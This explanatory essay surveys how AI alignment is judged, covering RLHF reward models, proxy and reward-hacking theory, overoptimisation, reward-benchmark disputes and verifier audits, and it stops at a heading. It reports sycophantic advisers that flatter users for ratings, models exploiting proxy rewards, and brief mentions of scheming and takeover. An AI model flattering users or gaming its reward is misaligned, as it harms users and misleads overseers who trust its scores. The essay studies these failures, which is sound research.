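# Judging whether AI alignment has succeeded: reward, agreement with human values, and the coherence of human-AI systems

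## What it means to judge alignment successful

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or in keeping with what people value. In 1960, before the term was in use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept to that sentence.

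Researchers agree on little beyond this rough statement. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 papers and found that their definitions of alignment were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. This is partly because "what people want" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that what a person intends can differ from what is good for that person. So when a company announces that its model is well aligned, it could mean that the model scores well on some scale, that it behaves as people think it should, or that people who work with it do well over time. These claims need different evidence, and a system can meet one of them while failing the others.

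### How a language model learns from human feedback

Much of the argument concerns language models and one method of training them. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. After only its initial training on web text, it continues a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model that was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplied the right name, and then went on to produce text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

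Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic remedy. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and turned the model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. The team then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. This used about 33,000 prompts.
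3. The assistant answered some 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model gave each answer a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant so that answers with high numbers became more likely.

The assistant in the third step is called the *policy*, because it is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The number is called the *reward*.

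The second step is where human judgement enters, so the arithmetic is worth a look. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, $r(x,y)$ is the number for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the reward has no natural zero. A high reward means that people would probably choose the answer over the alternatives, which is a weaker claim than saying the answer is good.

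Developers have added to the training process since 2022, and Lambert now describes human feedback as one part of it. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a check, such as a test of a mathematical answer, replaces the reward model. Lambert calls the reward signal from human feedback "at best a proxy" and says developers have to limit optimisation to keep the signal useful.

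### Target, criterion and measure

InstructGPT also illustrates the difference between three things that people often confuse. The *target of training* is the quantity the algorithm is meant to increase, in this case the reward model's score. The *criterion of success* is the condition that would make the system aligned. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that acts in accordance with the user's intention, both explicit (follow the instruction) and implicit (stay truthful, do no harm). A *measure* is an observable quantity used as evidence that the system meets the criterion. Their main measure was contractors' preferences in new comparisons, on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

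The contractors' ratings are good evidence of which answers they preferred, and contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The ratings are weaker evidence of what users intended, because the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed with one another on about 73% of examples, and could not see the context in which a customer would use an answer. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" states that the procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

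A *proxy* is a measure that someone optimises or reports in place of the thing it stands for. The reward is a proxy from the start, and the 85% becomes one when somebody quotes it as the degree to which the model is aligned. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A predicts routine driving on wide roads slightly better than model B, but copes much worse with rare hazards. Because the hazards barely affect the average, A gets the better imitation score even though it is the more dangerous car. There is no such gap when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker does the scoring, since passing the check is success, but few of the things people want from an assistant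 can be scored this way.

### What to align, and to what

A definition of alignment should say what is supposed to be aligned and what it should be aligned to. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) use these two questions to distinguish three ideals in the machine learning literature, which differ on both. Under *task reliability*, an AI's measurable behaviour should match its developers' intentions. Under *social judiciousness*, AI systems, considered in real settings with the institutions and people around them, should have effects that meet an external moral or social standard. Under *takeover avoidance*, the outcomes that future, far more capable systems would steer towards should leave human control intact.

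A system can meet one ideal and fail another. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, succeeds on the first ideal but may fail the second if it feeds addiction or polarisation. Whether a change counts as an improvement can also depend on the ideal. Training a model to make fewer things up looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation. Someone worried about takeover may object that the training makes the model more competent, and so better at scheming, unless it is combined with specific countermeasures.

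How much this matters depends on how often the ideals collide. Jha and colleagues grant that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve more than one ideal, and they leave the rate at which fewer hallucinations bring more ability to scheme as a question for later experiments. Their argument therefore establishes that conflicts are possible and gives plausible cases. It does not show that conflicts are common. The point about the two terms stands either way, and the three criteria that concern us here also judge different things:

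- *Reward*: a system is aligned if its behaviour scores well on the reward that represents what its makers or users want, so the thing to judge is the AI's score.
- *Agreement with human values*: a system is aligned if it acts in keeping with what people hold to be worth pursuing or respecting, so the thing to judge is the relation between its conduct and those values.
- *Joint coherence*: a system is aligned if the people and the AI together stay intelligible to each other, work to compatible ends and recover from disturbance, so the thing to judge is the joint system over time.

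Reward and agreement with human values both have large technical literatures, but support for joint coherence comes mostly from position papers, one company's research programme and measures borrowed from the study of teamwork.

### Six months with an adviser

An invented case shows how a system can do well by one criterion and badly by another. Ruth has fallen out with her colleague Daniel over a missed deadline, and for six months she discusses it with an AI adviser about twice a week. She can rate each conversation, and the company trains the adviser with a reward model trained on ratings like hers. When calm, Ruth would say she wants to be fair to Daniel, admit her share of the fault, and be able to work with him again.

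Suppose the adviser always tells Ruth that Daniel behaved badly and she did nothing wrong. Ruth feels understood and gives the adviser top marks, so it passes on reward. It fails on agreement, because it helps her to be unfair in a way she would reject. The pair also do badly as a joint system, because Ruth wants the quarrel to end, while the adviser has learned to say whatever earns her approval. When Daniel sends a friendly message that does not fit their account of him, they cannot make sense of it, and the advice contradicts itself from one week to the next.

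Another adviser is honest, asks about Daniel's side and leaves the decisions to Ruth. Ruth's own values would support its conduct in any single transcript. But she dislikes its questions and rates it poorly. She also cannot follow the reasons for its advice, and she begins to leave things out of what she tells it. By the fourth month Daniel has a new manager and the original dispute no longer matters, but the adviser is still working from her account of the second month, and neither she nor the adviser notices. This adviser meets the standard of agreement but fails on reward and joint coherence.

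In a third version, Ruth and the adviser plan to collect Daniel's mistakes until the firm dismisses him. They understand each other very well, catch each other's slips and adjust when something goes wrong. They work very well as a joint system, but the plan violates the fairness that Ruth says she values, and Daniel would object to it too. The adviser also scores poorly, because the reward model gives higher scores to warm, soothing replies and this adviser writes terse lists of tasks.

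These cases show that the criteria are independent, but not how often real systems meet one and fail another. Only the first case has direct experimental support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that was either sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree) or not. People who used the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the other model. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour flattery. However, the study covers only one conversation per person and relies on what people said they would do.

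Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who took personal problems to a sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than people who used a neutral AI did, but were a little less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more. This is in slight tension with the result on repair, but the two teams asked different questions and may also have used different baselines. Ibrahim's neutral AI took no side, whereas in a companion experiment by Cheng and colleagues the non-sycophantic answer agreed with a consensus that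 the user was wrong. Three weeks is also much shorter than six months, so Ruth's case goes beyond what either study observed.

### Four tests for a criterion

A criterion for alignment should pick out what we care about. It fails if a system can satisfy it and still do what nobody wanted, as the flattering adviser does when the criterion is reward. Judging a system by whether things end badly does not solve this problem, as Großmann (2026) explains in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. If nobody states the intention beforehand, almost any bad result can later be called "unintended", and the charge of misalignment becomes impossible to refute. Daniel, for example, might resign for reasons unrelated to the adviser. Whatever the criterion is, someone has to state it before the six months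 begin.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that measuring degrees of alignment is circular for complex goals. To measure how far a system falls short of the true objective, we must first write that objective down, but if we could do that, we would train on it and the gap would disappear. This argument counts against any single number for alignment as a whole. It proves less about particular failures, since we can tell that the flattering adviser let Ruth down without a full theory of what she wants.

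A more practical difficulty is that a measure taken in one place may not hold in another. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write behaviour in use as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the software around it (instructions, memory, tools, interface) and $C$ is the setting, including the users and the oversight. They imagine two clinics that run the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction, and the other has the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. Testing $M$ alone cannot reveal this difference in behaviour. They also had coders examine 16 alignment benchmarks, none of which scored whether an answer helps the user to check it, a serious gap for anyone who wants to judge more than the AI's output.

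*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) separates the system's behaviour, changes in use, and outcomes for the user. Over a longer period, all three also need to be recorded, because none is a substitute for another. For Ruth, the three would be how often the adviser endorses her view, how often she consults it, and how she gets on with Daniel.

*Does it survive being optimised?* A measure can track its criterion well until somebody starts to push on it. Overoptimisation is the name for pushing so far that the thing the measure stands for gets worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a defence. Instead of one score, write many specific requirements, each with its own loss $\ell$ (a number for how badly the system does), its own set of situations $\mathcal{D}$ and a threshold $\tau$ for what is acceptable. Train on some, keep others back, and aim for a system $h$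 that makes

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\big)$$

small, which is the chance that it violates a requirement drawn at random. Once the system meets a requirement, doing still better on it earns nothing, so smooth driving on wide roads cannot pay for a collision.

The simplest method for this defence estimates how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on those it trained on. By its formula, estimating that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 fresh requirements. It is hard to imagine anyone writing 3,500 independent requirements for a good adviser on office quarrels, and even then the guarantee would cover only the kinds of requirement somebody had thought to include.

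A standard for judging alignment may no longer apply when the AI is more capable than its judges. InstructGPT's contractors could read two short answers and compare them, but Shen and colleagues note that human evaluation becomes slow or infeasible as tasks grow more complex. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to reduce the effort of supervision and to help the supervisors. A proof checker avoids the problem because checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it was not. Ruth has no such checker, so if the adviser understands office politics and her own moods much better than she does, her ratings are little evidence of whether its advice was sound.

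According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), researchers have no direct signal of whether a deployed model will take a misaligned action. They rely instead on behavioural evaluations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and trials on weaker and safer models. A system may still meet or fail a criterion for alignment when nobody can judge it directly. But researchers then have to infer from evidence about weaker systems whether a stronger one meets the criterion, and that inference is hard to check.

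## Reward as the criterion

A system meets the reward criterion if its behaviour scores well, and "scores well" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set out in the standard way. An agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$ and arrives in state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives that step a number. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less:

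$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because the policy and the world can involve chance, one policy may produce many trajectories. The policy's *expected return*, $J(\pi)$, is the average return over these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, fit language models into this scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with the token added. Only the reward is missing, because a conversation doesn't come with a score the way a game does, so a reward model has to supply one.

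*Regret* is the return lost by using one policy instead of a better one. Suppose that, under the reward Ruth really means, an honest adviser has an expected return of 10, a flattering adviser 4, and the worst possible adviser 0. Using the flattering adviser instead of the honest one has a regret of 6, which is 60% of the difference between the honest adviser's return and the worst adviser's.

### Three claims about a high score

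"The model gets a high reward" can mean any of the following:

- *Training reward*: the system has a high expected return on the numbers its training algorithm used. Developers can check this by running the system and taking an average.
- *Learned reward*: the system has a high expected return on a function that somebody fitted to human judgements, such as a reward model. Developers can compute this too, but the function is an estimate and may be wrong about answers unlike those people compared.
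- *Intended reward*: the system has a high expected return on the reward its designers really meant. Only this would make the system aligned, and nobody can compute it for an open-ended assistant.

InstructGPT's training reward came from a learned reward model. A developer can also train on one reward model and test on another, or use a program to check the answers instead of a reward model. In each case, the developer still has to argue that a system with a high score also does well on the intended reward.

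Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest why a high reward often does not mean that a model does what people want. People want many things from an answer, such as truthfulness, an appropriate tone and safety, and a reward model reduces them to one number. Very different answers can then get the same score. A weak judge might rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It organises known failures, including the flattery that user ratings encourage, but does not predict how large the failure will be in a given system.

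### The case for reward

The main attraction of reward is that it is exact. Once somebody has fixed the environment and the reward function, every policy has one expected return, and comparing returns settles which of two policies is better. Regret measures the size of failures, so they can be compared too. An algorithm can also use the reward to improve the system, which it cannot do with a sentence such as "be fair to Daniel".

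Even a rough reward can help a good deal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with an unmodified copy of the same model judging its answers. The trained model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.1. Most of the gain came in general conversation, while scores on mathematics and code mostly fell or stayed level.

There is also an argument that reward is general enough to express any goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, put forward the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. Four of them are the classical axioms of expected utility:

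1. The person can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them.
2. The rankings never go round in a circle.
3. If the person prefers A to B, then mixing each with the same chance of some third prospect does not reverse the preference.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth condition, adding the same first step to the start of two possible futures can change the difference in value between them only by shrinking it by a discount factor. We can then write the value of a future as the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

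People can reasonably violate these conditions. Ruth may be unable to rank being fair to Daniel but passed over for promotion against being promoted but unfair to him, in which case she has no ranking of the two for a reward function to represent. The result also assumes fixed preferences, but an adviser may change what Ruth wants as it talks to her.

Reward functions are also limited by their inputs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose Ruth talks to her adviser on Mondays and Thursdays, and is happy with a formal or informal tone as long as it is the same on both days. The reward function assigns one number to each tone on each day, four in all. The returns of the two consistent policies add up to the sum of these four numbers,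 and so do the returns of the two mixed policies. The consistent policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both mixed ones.

Including a record of Monday's tone in Thursday's state solves this problem. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so the problem doesn't arise within one conversation, though it can across several if the model keeps no memory. A designer could go further and define the reward over what Ruth and the adviser do together. The reward hypothesis is therefore fairly strong as a claim about what rewards can express, but it implies only that a suitable reward exists, not how to find it.

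### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

One way to find the reward is to infer it from people's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) studied this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that it has too many solutions. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Many less trivial rewards usually fit too.

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). Without it, the person's reward is even harder to infer. A man who loses at chess every evening may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or not care about the result and move his pieces out of habit. Each explanation pairs a reward with a way of choosing actions, and all three fit every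 game he has played.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot just pick the simplest account, as we normally would, because some absurd accounts are about as simple as the reasonable one. For instance, we can flip any account so that the man has the opposite reward and always tries to minimise it. Describing this flip takes hardly any extra words. To rule such accounts out, we need assumptions about how people make mistakes, and we cannot get those from behaviour alone.

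In practice, developers do make such assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people tend to choose the answer with the higher reward, which rules out the flipped account. It does not rule out raters making the same mistake every time, in which case the reward model will learn the mistake as a preference.

The same ambiguity applies to the AI. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as A is available, the agent goes there and behaves perfectly. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. We therefore cannot tell from a perfect test score which of the two rewards the agent has learned, unless the tests include situations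 where the rewards lead to different behaviour.

### Can a proxy be safe without being right?

We may not need the exact reward, because a proxy could leave out details and still never mislead us. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible.

Fix an environment with finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies to choose from. Call the intended reward $R_1$ and the proxy $R_2$, with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. The pair is *hackable* on this set if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

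$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ increases expected return under the proxy but decreases it under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *unhackable* if no such policies exist. A reward is *trivial* on the set if it gives every policy there the same expected return. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order.

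By the theorem, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. "Contains an open set" means, roughly, that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities we can adjust slightly in every way without leaving the set. The set of all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state) meets this condition. On that set, a useful proxy must therefore rank every policy correctly to ensure that increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

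In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues give a geometrical picture that helps explain the result. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each possible step, with later steps discounted. Its expected return is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward acts like an arrow pointing in the direction of improvement. If we are free to move in any direction, we can always find a small move that increases expected return under one reward and decreases it under another, unless their arrows point the same way (equivalence) or one arrow has no length (triviality).

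The conclusion no longer follows when the list of policies is finite. Suppose a company has three finished models whose true returns are 1, 2 and 3, and whose proxy returns are 1, 1 and 3. The proxy ties the two weaker models, but it never ranks a worse model above a better one. So a proxy that is safe for choosing among finished models may be unsafe for training, where an algorithm can make many small adjustments.

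The theorem establishes that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. A proxy counts as hackable whether it misorders two nearly identical policies or leads to disaster, so the theorem doesn't tell us how much we could lose by using a given proxy, which is what we would like to know. It is also unclear how directly the theorem covers language models. A model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can reach need not contain an open set, as the theorem assumes.

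### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing the raw numbers of two reward functions does not answer this. If we double every reward, the numbers change a lot but the ranking of policies stays the same. *Potential shaping* leaves the ranking alone as well. Here a designer picks a function $\Phi$ that gives each state a value and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

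An agent gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it on leaving, so over a whole trajectory these changes to its reward cancel out, except for a term that depends only on where it started.

EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes these irrelevant differences by putting both rewards into a standard form in which shaping has no effect. It then samples many possible steps and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 when the rewards agree perfectly up to scale and 1 when they are exact opposites. Computing it requires no training, which saves money and means that a failure of the training algorithm can't be mistaken for a fault in the reward.

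Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits regret. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are optimal policies for the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the numbers in $R_A$. The constant $K$ is large when the sample of steps underrepresents those that the optimal policies often take.

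Skalse and colleagues accept that EPIC bounds a kind of regret, but argue that regret should be measured relative to the range between the best and worst policies, $\max J - \min J$. The EPIC bound instead scales with the size of the reward function, which can be much larger. Suppose the range is 1, but the size of the reward function is 1,000 because it contains large bonuses and penalties that cancel for every policy. Leaving constants aside, an EPIC distance of 0.001 then permits a loss of $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$. That is the whole range, so the bound does not rule out even the worst policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that no constant can fix this, and that the EPIC distance can be positive even when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

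Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC. It removes shaping, and also any difference that disappears once we average over where an action might lead. Then it rescales both rewards and measures how far apart they are. For some constant $U$, every STARC distance $d$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

whenever the proxy $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. This covers any change that looks like an improvement on the proxy, and not just a jump to the optimal policy. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such change really would cost a lot.

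In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the corresponding version of STARC had 0.856. However, STARC depends on how the environment responds to actions. EPIC was designed to work without that information, and its bound extends to environments nobody has tried. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can simply sample from the environment of interest. Sampling is reasonable for a simulator, but harder for a chat assistant whose environment includes its users.

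STARC's guarantees also concern exact distances, which are hard to obtain outside small problems. On a simulated task of reaching a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The estimated distance was about 0.90, although the correct distance was 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, so they ranked the three rewards correctly despite being inaccurate.

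The greater obstacle is that both methods compare a proxy with the intended reward, which we do not have. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, reasoning that a reward is more likely to be correct if several methods arrive at similar ones. This helps against accidental errors but not errors that all the methods inherit from the same raters.

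### What happens when training pushes too far

Researchers can still study regret by experiment if they choose the "true" reward themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against one of these proxies, and measured how the score from the large model changed.

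One of their methods was *best-of-n sampling*: the language model writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest reward. To measure how far this moves the system from where it started, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when nothing has changed. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

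$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning the curve was $d\,(a - b\ln d)$ instead.

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward rises from 0 to 1.6 at $d = 2$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It then falls to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and to zero at $d = 10$, while the proxy keeps rising. Someone who sees only the proxy would think the system at $d = 8$ is much better than the one at $d = 2$, although their true rewards are equal.

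These values make the arithmetic easy but are not realistic. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching $d = 5$ would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers. In real experiments, $a$ and $b$, and therefore the position of the peak, depend on the quality of the proxy, and better proxies allow more optimisation before the decline.

The law is now mainly of historical interest because it describes one family of models and its "true" reward was itself a model's score. Later work has extended the general finding and complicated the remedies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Performance could start to worsen before the algorithm had finished its first pass through the data.

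As a remedy, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this can fail when the proxy makes rare but extremely large errors, because a small change in behaviour is then enough to get a huge undeserved reward.

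The other remedy is to use several reward models and trust an answer only when they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that this nearly eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the models in an ensemble often made the same errors, which the language model learned to exploit. Both results make sense if ensembles remove only the errors that their reward models don't share.

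### Do tests of reward models predict good training?

Developers need to know whether a reward model is good before they spend money on training with it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is correct, and passes if the correct one gets the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of these prompts.

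RewardBench 2 bases its claim that benchmark scores correlate highly with downstream performance on a test of 113 reward models. Each model had to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

*R-Align* appears to contradict it. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. On a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, the judges were right 87.9% and 88.5% of the time, and their scores were also close on two other benchmarks. They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

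Over the judges they tested, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the results of training. The two teams, however, measured different things:

| | Malik and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 113 reward models for picking answers, 17 for training | A small set of judges that write out reasons |
| Benchmark task | Mostly one right answer among four | One right answer of two |
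| Use of the reward | Picking the best of 16 answers; reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Spread of accuracy | Wide | Narrow |
| When they measured the trained model | At its best checkpoint | Repeatedly during training |
| Main result | Correlation of 0.87 for picking answers | Correlation of 0.38 for training |

The most important difference is how strongly each use optimizes the reward. Choosing the best of 16 answers optimizes it only mildly ($d \approx 1.4$ by the best-of-n formula), and all the candidates are answers the original model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers it would hardly ever have produced. The model is then more likely to reach answers the judge scores wrongly, and it will produce more of them if they earn a high reward.

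Malik and colleagues' training runs support this explanation. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same performance. Results dropped sharply when developers had built the reward model and the language model from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top score. The team concluded that accuracy is necessary for good training but "not sufficient". So the 0.87 should not be quoted as evidence about reinforcement learning, and the conflict with *R-Align* is smaller than it looks.

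Two features of the designs probably widen the gap. When all the judges have similar accuracy, as in *R-Align*, small chance differences matter more and the correlation tends to be low. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a model that improved and later collapsed would still have looked good in their results.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to *spurious correctness*, in which the judge picks the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, someone says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is kind, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly picks the kind reply, but does so because that reply has bullet points. This counts as a success on a benchmark, but a language model trained by that judge may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

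On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reasons matched too, the correlation with training results rose from 0.38 to 0.92.

The comparison between these two judges does not prove that bad reasons caused the collapse. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the model it was training and RRM-32B does not, which could be part of the explanation. The measure is also somewhat circular, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other judges' reasons matched them, and it had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness.

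A second experiment in *R-Align* is more convincing because it holds the starting model fixed. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to be a more accurate judge, rewarding it only for correct choices. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the language model trained with it averaged slightly lower than before, at 57.6 instead of 58.1. They rewarded another copy only when both the choice and the reasons were right. That copy reached 89.8% accuracy, and the language model trained with it averaged 59.7. These differences are small, and some individual scores went the other way. Still, they show that a judge can become much more accurate on the benchmark without producing a better language model when used for training.

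### A good checker can look bad

A low score can mislead as well. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks where success has several parts and a separate checker scores each part. In one task, the answer to a school mathematics problem must be right and appear in a box. A developer who wants to know whether the box checker still works would naturally collect fresh answers from the latest model and see whether the checker scores the successful ones higher than the failures.

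The usual statistic for this is the AUC. It is the probability that the checker ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Let $q$ be the share of failures that do have a box and failed for some other reason. A perfect box checker always ranks a success above an answer with no box. If the failed answer has a box, the checker sees no difference and the result is a tie. Its AUC is therefore

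$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

Before training, $q$ was 0.16, so a perfect checker would score 0.92. After training, the model used the box almost every time. Its success rate rose from 30% to 65%, and nearly all the remaining failures had a box, so $q$ rose to 0.96 and a perfect checker would score only 0.52. The real checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 because the model now rarely omitted the box, even though the checker could still detect a missing box almost without error.

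A developer who reacted to the low score could cause damage. In an experiment on emotions in text, Cieślak and Łubiński compared a checker for one emotion with a score that mixed in information about another. The dedicated checker was better at identifying its emotion (an AUC of 0.679 against 0.570), but the mixture scored higher on the test of overall success (0.681 against 0.442). They picked this pair of emotions after looking at the data, so the result shows only that such a reversal can happen. In another study, on heart recordings and with predictions registered in advance, replacing checkers in response to the test led to more violations of the constraints the checkers were meant to enforce.

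The remedy is to test each checker on the failures it is meant to detect, and to keep examples of those failures for retraining. Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any company uses exactly the procedure they criticise, but they point out that its components are common. Their result matters for any reward that developers keep updating as the model improves, because a change in the score may come from a change in the model, the checker or the mix of remaining mistakes.

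### When the score depends on what counts as success

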